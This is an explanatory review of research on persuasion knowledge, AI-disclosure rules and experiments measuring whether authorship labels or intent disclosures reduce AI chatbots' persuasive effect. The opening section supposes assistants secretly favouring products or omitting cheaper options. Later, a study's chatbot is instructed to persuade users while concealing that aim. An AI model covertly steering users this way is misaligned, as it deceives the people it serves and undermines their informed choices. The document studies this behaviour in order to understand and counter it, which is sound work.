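# Persuasion Knowledge, AI Disclosure and Resistance to Influence by AI Assistants

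## How people recognise and resist persuasion

Persuasion knowledge is what a person believes about persuaders' motives and tactics, and about how to deal with them. The term comes from consumer psychology, the study of how people respond to advertising and selling. A shopper uses persuasion knowledge when she suspects that a carpet shop with a "closing down" sign isn't really closing. A voter uses it when he checks who paid for a leaflet before reading its claims.

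People ask AI assistants for facts, advice and recommendations, and a company that runs one can instruct it to favour a product or an opinion without telling the user. One remedy is disclosure, which means telling people that a text comes from an AI or that a system is trying to persuade them. Whether this protects people depends on what they do with the information. Psychologists have mostly studied this with salespeople, sponsored articles and television programmes.

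### The persuasion knowledge model

The standard account comes from *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994), which objected that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics. Researchers had mostly taken the persuader's point of view and asked which messages work. Friestad and Wright instead described an encounter between an agent, such as a company or a salesperson, and the target it tries to persuade. In the model, the target also has goals and uses what she knows to reach them.

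The target of a persuasion attempt draws on three kinds of knowledge. Topic knowledge concerns the subject being discussed, such as what a decent winter coat costs or how long a laptop battery should last. Agent knowledge concerns the party trying to persuade, including its traits, competence and likely aims. Persuasion knowledge covers how persuasion works, which tactics sellers use, which of them are fair, and how one might respond. The agent has its own topic and persuasion knowledge, along with knowledge of the target, such as what a customer wants, worries about and can afford.

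In the model, the target's belief about whether a remark is a trick shapes her response, even when that belief is wrong. She may see a trick in an honest remark or miss one in a dishonest remark. The model was developed around selling that people can usually see. According to Nielsen, Bellger and Siems, Friestad and Wright's typical cases were television advertisements, campaigns across several media and conversations with salespeople.

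The model's most distinctive idea is the change of meaning that occurs when a person comes to see an act as a tactic. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, use the example of advertisers who put babies and puppies in their advertisements to stir emotion. Once a viewer recognises the puppy as a device for attaching a warm feeling to a brand of paint, she can ask whether the device is fair and why the paint needs it. She will tend to see the next puppy in the same way, and the new meaning can spread well beyond the original case. Fransen and colleagues cite an argument by Darke and Ritchie that people may generalise from one bad experience to the belief that all advertising is untruthful.

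In the model, coping is any response the target makes to a recognised influence attempt, whether or not the target resists. Many studies equate coping with resistance in practice, because they measure whether people rate a product lower. But a car buyer may know that the salesman earns a commission and still ask him which engine gives less trouble, and a smoker may recognise a health campaign as persuasion and be grateful for it. Persuasion knowledge can also work in the agent's favour. Isaac and Grayson found in 2017 that people who draw on it judge an agent more favourably when the agent uses a tactic they regard as credible.

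Fransen and colleagues sort the ways people resist persuasion into four families: avoiding the message, contesting it, processing it in a biased way, and strengthening the view they already hold. Persuasion knowledge matters most for contesting. People can contest the content by arguing back, the source by dismissing its expertise or honesty, or the tactic itself. Dismissing the source takes less effort than arguing back because it needs only one cue. Fransen and colleagues link contesting mainly to a fear of being deceived, which a disclosure is likely to raise. They also distinguish motivated resistance from a lack of attitude change. A dull advertisement may change nobody's opinion without anybody having resisted it, so an experiment in which a message fails to persuade does not by itself show that people resisted it.

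### A compliment before and after the sale

A customer tries on a jacket, and the shop assistant tells him that it suits him. He has some topic knowledge (the cloth is good, the price is high), some agent knowledge (she works here and may earn commission) and some persuasion knowledge (compliments help to sell clothes). If he puts these together, he stops treating the compliment as evidence about the jacket and sees it as a sales tactic. He might then ignore it, ask a friend, or accept it anyway because he agrees.

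Now suppose she says the same words after he has paid. She no longer has the obvious motive, although she might still want him to keep the jacket or shop there again. Does he think the remark is sincere?

Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, proposed that people use persuasion knowledge when they infer that a persuasion motive may lie behind a salesperson's behaviour. They proposed that this inference depends on whether the motive is accessible, meaning that it comes readily to mind, and on whether the person has spare mental capacity, since working out why somebody said something takes effort. A customer in the middle of a purchase has less spare capacity than a bystander watching the same exchange, because the customer is busy listening, answering and deciding.

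Campbell and Kirmani's experiments compared busy targets with unbusy observers. They also varied how accessible the salesperson's motive was. According to Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)*, they did this through timing, since flattery before the purchase made the motive easier to see than flattery after it. When the motive was highly accessible, both groups used persuasion knowledge to judge the salesperson. When it was less accessible, busy targets were less likely than observers to use that knowledge and rated the salesperson as more sincere.

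Xing also describes findings that busy targets became more suspicious after a reminder of persuasion motives that was unrelated to the shop, but not after a reminder of persuasion tactics in general. This matters for disclosure because a customer can know that flattery is a sales tactic and still fail to apply that knowledge if he has not considered the assistant's motive.

*Christmas Clerks Beware* (Chan, 2006), a university news report, describes a field study by Kelley Main, Darren Dahl and Peter Darke in which 102 students bought sunglasses at a campus kiosk. Clerks flattered some buyers before the purchase, flattered others after it, and chatted with the rest without flattering them. The buyers then rated the clerk's trustworthiness. Flattery made buyers distrust the clerk even when it came after the sale and could no longer help to close it. Dahl called suspicion the consumer's "default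 position".

The two studies can be reconciled because Campbell and Kirmani compared customers with onlookers, while the sunglasses study compared flattered customers with unflattered ones. A customer can trust a salesperson somewhat less after a late compliment and still be fooled by it more than a bystander is. The studies do disagree about mechanism, because suspicion should not need spare attention if it is a reflex. Fransen and colleagues likewise cite evidence that people can use persuasion knowledge automatically and without awareness. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, argue that the field has been better at demonstrating effects than at explaining them, and they suggest turning to dual-process theories, which separate fast, automatic reactions from slow, deliberate ones. This seems right, because a reflex and a considered inference could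 both lower trust, but only the inference is likely to help people distinguish an honest compliment from a calculated one.

Frame of mind matters as well, at least when the signs are ambiguous. Kirmani and Zhu (2007), in *Vigilant Against Manipulation*, showed 129 students an advertisement for a digital camera called Calan. Beforehand, some students wrote about their hopes and aspirations, and others about their duties and obligations, an exercise that puts people on their guard. The advertisement came in three versions:

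- In the least suspicious, the magazine *Consumer Reports* had found that Calan took better pictures than named rivals.
- In the middle version, the magazine had compared it only with an unnamed "leading brand".
- In the most suspicious, the unnamed comparison came from Calan's own study.

Average attitude to the brand fell from 4.32 to 3.82 to 3.05 on a seven-point scale as the intent to manipulate became more obvious. Students in a hopeful frame of mind and those in a vigilant one gave similar ratings to the least and the most suspicious versions, but the hopeful students rated the middle version 4.41 and the vigilant students rated it 3.23. The vigilant students did not report more involvement or list more thoughts, so Kirmani and Zhu concluded that vigilance had changed what people looked for rather than how hard they thought. Each cell had only 20 to 23 students, so the exact size of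 the gap is uncertain. The pattern is still useful because individual differences appeared where one would expect them, in cases where a message could be either information or manipulation.

### Warnings in advance

If people often miss a motive because it doesn't come to mind, one answer is to warn them beforehand. Psychologists use the term "forewarning" for telling people ahead of time what a message will argue, or that it aims to persuade them. The usual explanation of why it works is that people argue back. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed in 1977 that people who expect a challenge to their views rehearse objections before it arrives.

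Later reviews kept that explanation. Fransen and colleagues, drawing on Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn's 2003 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies), report that forewarning encourages counterarguing. They add that forewarning works better with a longer delay before the message, because people need time to think of objections. People argue less with a story than with an open appeal because the intent to persuade is less clear, but they may start arguing again when something in the story reveals that intent.

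Counterarguing takes time and knowledge of the subject. A person who has followed a tax for years can prepare many counterarguments when she is warned about a speech on it. If she is warned only seconds before asking about an unfamiliar medicine, she has none to rehearse and can do little except become less trusting of everything the source says.

### Recognising an advertisement and understanding its intent

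Much of the evidence on disclosure concerns sponsored content, which is advertising in the form of something else, such as a paid newspaper article, a product in a film, or a blogger's post about a free gift. Regulators in Europe and the United States ask for labels on this content because its purpose is hidden. Many experiments compare people who see such a label with people who don't.

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues (2020) pooled 473 effect sizes from 61 papers with 57 separate data sets. (The introduction gives 51 papers and 47 data sets, but the abstract and method section both give the higher counts.) They expressed each effect as a correlation, where zero means that the label made no difference and one or minus one would mean that it accounted for all the variation in the outcome.

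| Outcome | Average correlation with disclosure | Data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the content as advertising | .255 | 19 |
| Understanding the intent to persuade | .257 | 17 |
| Resistance, such as scepticism | .110 | 10 |
| Credibility of the source or message | −.132 | 26 |
| Attitude to the brand | −.108 | 33 |
| Recall of the brand | .104 (not significant) | 12 |
| Intention to buy or otherwise favour the brand | −.023 (not significant) | 19 |

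Labels help people recognise persuasion more than they help them resist it. The correlation of .257 between labelling and recognition corresponds to a gap of about half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers spread) if the labelled and unlabelled groups are equal in size. The effect on brand attitude is closer to a fifth of a standard deviation, and there is almost no effect on what people intend to do.

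The main contribution of Eisend and colleagues was to separate recognition from understanding, the first two rows of the table, which look like the same measure. Recognition means seeing that an item is advertising, while understanding means grasping that somebody made it to sell a product or change an opinion. A reader can recognise advertising without much understanding of its purpose, as when they notice the word "sponsored" above an article and read on as before.

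To find out whether recognising the advertisement or understanding its intent matters, they built a path model, a set of linked regressions that estimates how far each variable predicts the next. Disclosure raised recognition (.255), and recognition raised understanding (.294). Disclosure also raised understanding directly (.182). Understanding the intent had a total effect of −.326 on attitude to the brand, while the total effect of recognising the advertisement was −.023, which was not statistically different from zero.

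More than half of the effect of understanding was direct, and most of the rest came through resistance and lower credibility. The total effect of recognition was near zero because it combines opposing effects. Recognising an advertisement helps people to understand its intent, which lowers their opinion of the brand. It also helps them to remember the brand (.278), and people tend to rate a brand they remember slightly higher (.200). A label that helps people recognise an advertisement but not understand its intent may therefore slightly benefit the advertiser.

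Eisend and colleagues interpret the result as flexible correction, in which people who understand the persuasive intent adjust their judgment to limit its effect. This interpretation is plausible but uncertain, because the experimenters controlled only whether people saw a disclosure. They measured understanding and attitude afterwards, so some people may have suspected the motive because they already disliked the brand. Some of the estimates linking these steps also rest on little data. The estimate for recognition and understanding uses four effect sizes from 689 people.

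The wording of disclosures gives more direct support for the distinction between recognition and understanding. Disclosures that named the persuasive intent had an effect of .449 on understanding, compared with .203 for those that did not, although the first figure is based on only six effect sizes. Disclosures that used the word "advertising" had a larger effect on recognition than those that did not (.418 against .204), and had no reliable effect on understanding. People seem to learn roughly what the disclosure contains. Noticing it also matters, since the effect on recognition was .396 in samples where everybody had noticed the disclosure and .209 in other samples.

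Disclosures after the content lowered brand attitude by .348, while disclosures at other times lowered it by only .048, the opposite of what research on forewarning would suggest. Understanding of intent was about the same in both cases (.278 and .254), so greater persuasion knowledge hardly explains the difference. People who learn the truth afterwards may feel tricked. Forewarning also works by giving people time to prepare counterarguments, so it may have less effect on product placements, such as a soft drink on a table in a film, which contain no argument to counter.

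The effects of disclosure also vary with age and over time. Disclosures hardly helped children and adolescents to recognise advertising (.019, against .300 for adults), and their effect on brand attitude weakened over the years. Eisend and colleagues found no such decline for persuasion knowledge, so people may still be learning from the label but minding it less. A later pooled analysis, *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), examined persuasion knowledge in general, not only in response to disclosure. Most research had found that persuasion knowledge increases coping and makes people less favourable to what marketers do, but these findings also varied considerably.

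### From knowing the source to correcting the judgment

Reaching a sound judgment after an influence attempt involves four steps. The person knows what the source is, knows that it is trying to persuade her and toward what, notices the influence in what she is reading or hearing, and corrects her judgment. This order is a simplification, since a person who distrusts every advertisement can correct for one without noticing anything particular about it. But each step can fail even when the others succeed, and the overall effect shrinks with each added step. In the path model of Eisend and colleagues, links of moderate strength combine into a small effect. The route from disclosure through recognition and understanding to brand attitude comes to .255 × .294 × −.326, or about −.024. The shorter route, which goes straight from disclosure to understanding, adds about −.059.

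Anybody who recognises an advertisement can guess that a company wants to sell something. Recognising an AI assistant reveals less about intent, because the same assistant may give a neutral answer about mortgages on one website and push a particular lender on another. An authorship label, which discloses that an AI wrote a text or that people are talking to one, therefore identifies the source but not the purpose. An intent disclosure states that the system is trying to persuade people, and toward what. Researchers have begun to test such disclosures on chatbots.

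People can know an assistant's motive without noticing when it acts on that motive. A user may know that an assistant favours one lender and still not see that it left a cheaper loan off the list. Noticing is even harder when nobody has disclosed the motive and the user has only the conversation to judge by.

Finally, to correct for a source's bias, people must estimate how much it has influenced their judgment. Those who correct too little stay partly persuaded, while those who correct too much become overly suspicious, like the sunglasses buyers who distrusted a compliment even though there was nothing left to sell them. Some people notice the influence but do not correct for it at all.

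## What labelling a message as AI-written changes

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer chatbots in the European Union to tell people they are talking to an AI. A growing number of US states have similar rules. Part of the reasoning is that people who know a source is an AI will weigh its answers more carefully. In experiments that test this with authorship labels, most people believe the label, but it often makes little difference to how much a written argument changes their minds.

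### What the rules require

Article 50 contains two duties that amount to authorship labels. One requires providers of AI systems that deal directly with people, such as chatbots and voice assistants, to design them so that people learn they are interacting with an AI. This doesn't apply if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), "You are interacting with an AI system" is enough if people see it by the start of the conversation. Calling the system an "assistant" or including a line in the terms and conditions is not enough. One prominent notice is usually sufficient, although the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice, health advice and AI companions.

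The other duty concerns published text on matters of public interest. An organisation that uses AI to write such text must label it, unless a person has reviewed the substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must at least check the facts, so correcting the spelling isn't enough. For example, a newspaper must label an AI-written summary of a town council's decision if nobody has reviewed it. The duty doesn't cover ordinary advertising copy, unless the copy makes claims about subjects such as health or consumer safety. It also doesn't cover a news summary that a chatbot writes for a single user, although that user should already know that the chatbot is an AI.

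Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) notes that an amendment to the Act deferred only certain obligations. It gave providers of existing systems until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, which software can detect but readers may never see, and did not delay the notices meant for people. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* includes an optional EU icon for labelled content.

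The European Commission says the chatbot notice should help people make informed decisions, avoid relying too heavily on the system and adjust their trust in it. But the notice only has to convey that the system is artificial, and need not mention any product or opinion the system favours. Under the guidelines, AI agents that carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts must also disclose who they are acting for. This may help people guess a motive.

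The United States has no comparable federal rule. Two labelling bills introduced in Congress in 2023, the AI Labeling Act and the AI Disclosure Act, did not pass, according to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025). The states have been more active. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in 2026.

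Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which sustain a relationship with the user or simulate human conversation more generally. All twelve require a clear notice that the user is communicating with an AI, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect in September 2026, and Tobey and colleagues expected the other nine to follow in 2027, though another legal guide, *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, dates Connecticut's to 1 October 2026. ZwillGen, a law firm, reports that six of the states require providers to repeat the notice every three hours for all users.

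Other state laws cover commerce more broadly. In Maine, a business must tell consumers they are dealing with a bot if they might otherwise think it is human. According to DLA Piper (2026), the state disclosure laws other than New York's appear to cover only one-to-one chats, not static advertisements. California's AI Transparency Act reaches beyond chats to content that people may share, but its duties concern images, video and audio (TechInformed, *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*). SB 1000, which took effect on 30 September 2026, amended the Act to cover smaller providers, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). Before the bill passed, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1000* (2026) described it as ending the requirement to offer users visible labels. An American who reads a persuasive essay by an AI may therefore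 see no label.

### A test with policy arguments

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested whether a label makes a written argument less persuasive. They recruited Americans through Prolific, a paid-survey website, and analysed the answers of 1,601 who passed an attention check. Each participant read a message arguing one of four policy positions: that geoengineering (large-scale intervention in the climate) is too risky to consider, that importing drugs threatens safety controls and the domestic industry, that colleges should pay their athletes, or that social media platforms should be liable for harmful posts. The researchers chose subjects on which few people had firm views, because a label can reduce a message's effect only if the message persuades some people to begin with.

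GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the messages in June 2024. The researchers asked it for about 100 words on each policy, with evidence from two expert sources and a quotation from an expert. They then corrected the factual errors by hand. The message about athletes, for example, gave the yearly revenue of college sports as $18.9 billion and cited a study that put an average college football player's market value at $178,000 a year. (Under the European guidelines, a publisher who checked the facts this carefully and took editorial responsibility might not need to label the message.)

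Participants first rated their agreement with the policy statement from 0 to 100. The researchers told a third of them that the information they would read came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", and another third that it came from a human policy expert with the same training. The rest received "information" with no stated author. Everyone read the same text on a given topic, then rated the policy again and answered questions about the message.

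Support rose by an average of 9.74 points. Gallegos and colleagues' 2025 preprint gives the averages for each group:

| Stated author | Rise in support | Rise in confidence | Willingness to share | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert AI model | 9.44 | 7.96 | 43.93 | 63.49 |
| Human policy expert | 10.73 | 8.29 | 45.66 | 64.75 |
| None | 9.35 | 6.79 | 45.61 | 63.86 |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. After adjusting for the policy and people's initial views, the researchers estimated that the AI label raised support by 0.11 points compared with no label. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −1.73 to 1.96. Compared with the human label, the AI label lowered support by an estimated 1.04 points, with an interval from −2.89 to 0.80.

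The experiment could have missed a small effect. The researchers planned it to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between the AI and human labels. The standard error they obtained, 0.94 points, implies the same chance of detecting a difference of about 2.6 points, but only about a one-in-five chance for a difference of one point. At the edge of the confidence interval, the AI label could have reduced a shift of about 9.4 points by 1.73 points, or a little under a fifth. That would leave most of the persuasion intact, but it could matter in a close election or a large health campaign, as Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge.

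Disbelief in the labels doesn't explain the result, since 92.0% of people who saw a label believed it. The test of belief was lenient, though. According to the preprint, people passed if they named the author they had been given or had not questioned the authorship before the survey raised it. When the researchers excluded those who failed, the gap between the AI and human labels widened to 1.82 points and came close to statistical significance (p = 0.063), while the gap between the AI label and no label stayed near zero. Any real difference may therefore be a small bonus for the human expert rather than a penalty for the AI.

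The comparison with no label matters most for policy, since human-written text would usually carry no label under a disclosure law. In the unlabelled group, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Some readers who saw the label would therefore already have suspected an AI. This mix of beliefs makes the comparison realistic, but it would also dilute any effect of learning that an AI was the author.

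A more serious limitation is that the label called the AI an "expert", whereas the European notice says only that a system is an AI. The word may have raised trust enough to hide a penalty for being an AI, and the study cannot separate the two effects. The total shift of 9.74 points also needs some caution, because everybody read a message and the second survey reminded them of their first answer. Some may have changed their answer because they thought the researchers expected it. This affects the size of the shift more than the comparison between labels, because it applied to all three groups.

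### Conversations with a chatbot

Earlier research on chatbots had suggested that disclosure could make persuasion much less effective. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and colleagues studied sales calls to customers of a financial company. Purchases fell by about 80% when the chatbot disclosed at the start of the call that it was a machine. Gallegos and colleagues cite other work from before 2025 that found people preferred humans to AI for requesting donations.

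A customer on a sales call can end it before hearing the whole pitch, whereas participants in the policy experiment had agreed to read the whole message and received payment for the survey. A label may therefore protect some people by leading them to stop listening, even if it does little for those who continue.

Later evidence is less discouraging for AI persuaders. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. It found that AI and human communicators had similar effects on perceptions, attitudes and behaviour, but that AI had less effect on intentions. AI influenced behaviour more than humans did in one-way formats such as newscasts, but not in live chats.

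In 2025, Boissin, Costello and colleagues tested the label in conversations. Their chatbot argued with 955 people about conspiracy theories and other poorly supported beliefs, and the researchers presented it as either an AI or a human expert. It reduced belief about equally well under both labels. Gallegos and colleagues cite this as support for their own result, which it extends from a short text to a dialogue where the chatbot could respond to each person's own reasons.

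The supposed author may matter so little because people are persuaded by the facts and evidence in a message. Thomas Costello and colleagues varied what a debunking chatbot could do in an experiment called *Just the facts*, and the chatbot lost its power to persuade when it had to argue without facts and evidence. Gallegos and colleagues give a similar explanation for their policy messages. A reader can find a revenue figure or an expert's quotation convincing whoever wrote the message.

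This explanation is also worrying, because a persuader can mislead people with true facts by choosing which ones to include. The message on geoengineering listed damage to ecosystems and the ozone layer, and its author had no reason to mention any benefits. Readers who learn that an AI wrote it still don't know what it left out. To suspect an omission, they would need some idea of what the author wanted them to conclude.

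At least one study has found that the supposed author matters. According to *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a narrative review, Ballot and colleagues had 554 people discuss COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Belief in the theories fell even among people who knew they were talking to a machine, but it fell further among those who thought they were talking to a human. This is closer to the policy experiment, which found a hint of an advantage for messages labelled as human-written, than to the result of Boissin and colleagues.

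### Judging a text and being moved by it

People can think less of a message and still change their minds because of it. Suppose a student reads the argument for paying college athletes, sees that an AI wrote it and rates it as not very credible. She may still remember the figure of $178,000 and decide that the players deserve a salary. An experiment that measures only her rating of the text can't show whether the label made her less likely to be persuaded. Gallegos and colleagues cite work by the political scientist Alexander Coppock showing that people's ratings of political content don't necessarily match how persuasive it is.

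Much of the evidence that labels have an effect comes from ratings. In Altay and Gilardi's *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), readers were sceptical of headlines with an AI label even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. Altay and Gilardi traced this to readers assuming that AI had done all the work unsupervised, when a journalist may have used it only to shorten a headline. A label can therefore make people doubt accurate reporting without helping them tell it from false reporting.

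Labelling some items also changes how people read the rest. Altay and Gilardi cite earlier research on fact-checks, which found that when platforms marked only some false stories as false, people considered the unmarked ones more believable and were more willing to share them. If AI labels work the same way, readers may take a missing label as a sign that a human wrote the text, or even that it is true. Readers could easily make this mistake under Article 50, because an article that an editor has reviewed needs no label even if an AI wrote all of it.

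Images offer stronger evidence that labels can change beliefs. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, ran two experiments with social media posts that contained AI-generated images. Some people saw a label and others did not. The table shows the effect of the label in standard deviations, with negative numbers meaning lower ratings:

| Outcome | First experiment | Second experiment |
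|---|---|---|
| Belief in the post's main claim | −0.21 | −0.25 |
| Credibility of the image | – | −0.34 |
| Willingness to share | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Willingness to "like" | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to look for more information | −0.11 | −0.08 |
| Willingness to comment or reply | −0.07 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |

The labels changed how people judged the picture and also lowered their belief in the claim itself. The effect on belief was at least ten times as large as the gap in perceived accuracy between the AI-labelled and unlabelled policy messages, which was about 0.02 standard deviations.

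One likely reason for the difference is that an image often serves as evidence. A picture of a flooded street is a reason to believe the street flooded, and a reader who learns that an AI made the picture loses that reason. A label on an argument about drug imports mostly shows who wrote it, which matters less to whether the claim is true because the argument's figures may be correct whoever wrote them.

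People who saw these labels were slightly less willing to look for more information and seem to have lost a little interest, whereas supporters of labels often expect them to make people think more critically, and so perhaps check more. Losing interest may be good enough when a post is false, but when a post is true, it means that fewer people find out that it is.

In health messages, the label sometimes seems to weaken the text itself. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* summarises three studies by Ji and Zhang of messages that corrected health misinformation. People rated the AI-generated corrections higher than human ones for argument strength and emotional appeal, but found their source less credible. Labelling the messages "AI-written" made them less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this.

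This conflicts with the policy experiment, and the wording of the labels may partly explain why. The label "expert AI model" gives readers a reason to trust the author that "AI-written" doesn't. Readers may also care more about the source when the subject is their own health. A patient has few ways to check a claim about a vaccine, so her trust in the author matters more than it would for someone reading about football salaries. Labels on accurate corrections would then do some harm, since they make people less willing to give up a false belief.

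### Age, attitudes and attention

Groups can react differently even when the average effect is close to zero. Gallegos and colleagues checked for differences by political party, education, age, prior knowledge of the policy and prior experience with AI, and found a clear one only for age. Among older participants, the AI label was 3.13 points less persuasive than the human label, with an interval from 0.46 to 5.80. That is nearly a third of the average shift, but the evidence is weak. The difference was barely significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the average participant was only about 40. The comparison was also with a message labelled as coming from a human expert, so it doesn't show that older people would resist a labelled message more than an unlabelled one.

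Experience with AI doesn't show whether someone likes or trusts it. A person may use a chatbot every week because she trusts it or because her employer requires it. The preprint lists general acceptance of AI or aversion to it as a possible influence that the study did not measure. If some people trust a message more because an AI wrote it and others trust it less, the label could affect many readers while barely changing the average. Such reactions could also cancel out over time, as people see AI systems succeed or fail at tasks they care about. When the experiment took place in July 2024, 17.3% of the participants had never used a conversational AI.

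A label can also fail because people don't notice it, as the research on sponsored content showed, or because they soon forget it. But inattention is unlikely to explain the result of the policy experiment. Before reading, participants in the AI group had to choose one of ten numbered "expert AI models", and the number appeared again above the text. Few real labels are that hard to miss. The European Commission warns of "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring notices that appear everywhere, and suggests reminders where people are at greater risk of being misled. Reminders may keep people aware that they are talking to an AI, but in the policy experiment, people who were told that the text came from an AI changed their views about as much as people who saw no label.

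## Telling people that an AI is trying to persuade them

Unlike an authorship label, an intent disclosure states a message's purpose. In August and September 2026, two teams published experiments on notices about persuasion, and both reported that the notices cut attitude change by about half.

### One chatbot and three notices

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared an intent disclosure with an authorship label. The experiment ran in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 took effect. The 1,500 participants were UK adults recruited from Prolific, with quotas for sex, age and party.

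Each participant first rated one of 60 policies on three scales from 0 to 100, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr averaged the three ratings. The participant then chatted with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, for two to six rounds and rated the policy again. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr took the policies from a 2025 experiment by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, favouring those on which the chatbots in that experiment had changed people's minds most.

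The chatbot's instructions, also taken from the 2025 experiment, were to act as a canvasser, lead with facts the user was unlikely to know, cite studies and experts, and not reveal that it was trying to persuade. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

Participants saw one of three versions of the page:

- The control group saw an ordinary chat window with no notice.
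- The label group first saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge, explaining that they were about to talk to an AI chatbot and not a person. They had to stay on the card for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the point throughout the chat.
- The intent group saw the same card with more on it. A highlighted box began, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", named the position it would argue for, and added that it had instructions to keep this quiet. The card also quoted the first part of those instructions word for word and listed the kinds of evidence the chatbot would use. The banner repeated that the chatbot had instructions to change the user's opinion.

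The server running the chatbot had no information about which version a participant had seen, so the chatbot could not adapt to the notice.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the control group, 13.1 in the label group and 6.3 in the intent group. After adjusting for people's initial views, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated that the intent disclosure reduced the rise by 6.83 points compared with the label (95% confidence interval 4.40 to 9.26). The same adjustment shrank the gap between the label and control groups to 0.06 points. The control group had started 1.7 points more favourable to the policies, so its support had slightly less room to rise.

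### Showing that a label does almost nothing

The 0.06-point difference was not statistically significant, but that alone doesn't show that the label had no effect, since a small or noisy experiment can miss a large effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect big enough to matter.

Before collecting data, they set the equivalence limits at 3.7 points in either direction, or about 0.15 standard deviations. One test checked whether they could rule out that the label reduced persuasion by 3.7 points or more, and a second checked whether they could rule out an increase that large. They would call the label equivalent to no notice only if both tests succeeded at the 5% level, which is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely within the limits. The interval ran from −1.97 to 2.08, well within the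 limits, so both tests succeeded.

"Equivalent" here means within 3.7 points. The label could still have removed almost 2 of the 12.6 points, or about a sixth of the effect. That is close to the largest reduction compatible with Gallegos and colleagues' results for policy messages, although their participants read a short text and participants in this study had a live conversation. Both experiments estimate that an authorship label has a near-zero effect on persuasion, with similar margins of error.

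Afterwards, 97.8% of the label group remembered the label, so few people had overlooked it. But 98% of the control group also knew that they had been talking to an AI chatbot, compared with 99% in the other two groups, and 29.5% of the control group falsely remembered seeing an AI label. The chatbot wrote long, polished, well-informed replies, which few people in 2026 would mistake for a human canvasser's.

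### Arguing back without getting angry

The table gives the adjusted differences between the groups on each outcome. The first two rows use scales from 0 to 100, and the rest use scales from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Label compared with no notice | Intent disclosure compared with label |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude after the chat | +0.06 | −6.83 |
| Warmth toward the chatbot | +1.35 | −5.02 |
| Feeling that it tried to manipulate them | +0.05 | +0.62 |
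| Persuasion knowledge | −0.14 | +0.71 |
| Counterarguing | +0.15 | +0.49 |
| Anger | +0.02 | +0.13 (not significant) |
| Acceptability of the campaign's methods | −0.05 | −0.34 |
| Support for penalising the campaign | −0.04 | +0.35 |

None of the differences in the label column was significant, while every difference in the other column was, except for anger.

Measured in standard deviations, persuasion knowledge rose the most, by about half of one. People rated whether they had been aware that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and could tell which strategies it was using. Both pieces of information were on the intent group's card, so their higher scores partly show that they had read and remembered it. The rise in counterarguing is more informative, because the card contained no instruction to argue. People in the intent group were more likely to report looking for flaws, arguing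 in their heads and thinking of contrary evidence.

Participants' messages showed the same pattern. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr searched the chats for phrases of open disagreement, such as "not convinced" or "I doubt". In the intent group, 15.5% of people used at least one, compared with 7.5% of the label group and 7.1% of the control group. The intent group also chatted for slightly longer, so people didn't resist by withdrawing.

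Reactance is the irritation people feel when somebody tries to limit their freedom to decide, and it can make them reject a message whatever its merits. It probably doesn't explain these results, because average anger stayed between 1.7 and 1.9 on the seven-point scale in all three groups. People seem to have examined the arguments more critically without taking offence. There is some doubt about this, because participants rated the policy before answering questions about counterarguing. Those who had not changed their minds might then have overstated how much they had argued against the message.

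The average may understate the disclosure's effect on people who took it in, since only 79.1% of the intent group correctly recalled it. If it affected only those who recalled it, the reduction among them would be about 8.6 points, or roughly two-thirds of the shift. This estimate is probably too high, because a disclosure can make people wary during a chat even if they forget it afterwards.

### A general warning

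Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a general warning about AI language models. It explained that the models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. Unlike an intent disclosure, the warning revealed nothing about the particular chatbot people were about to use.

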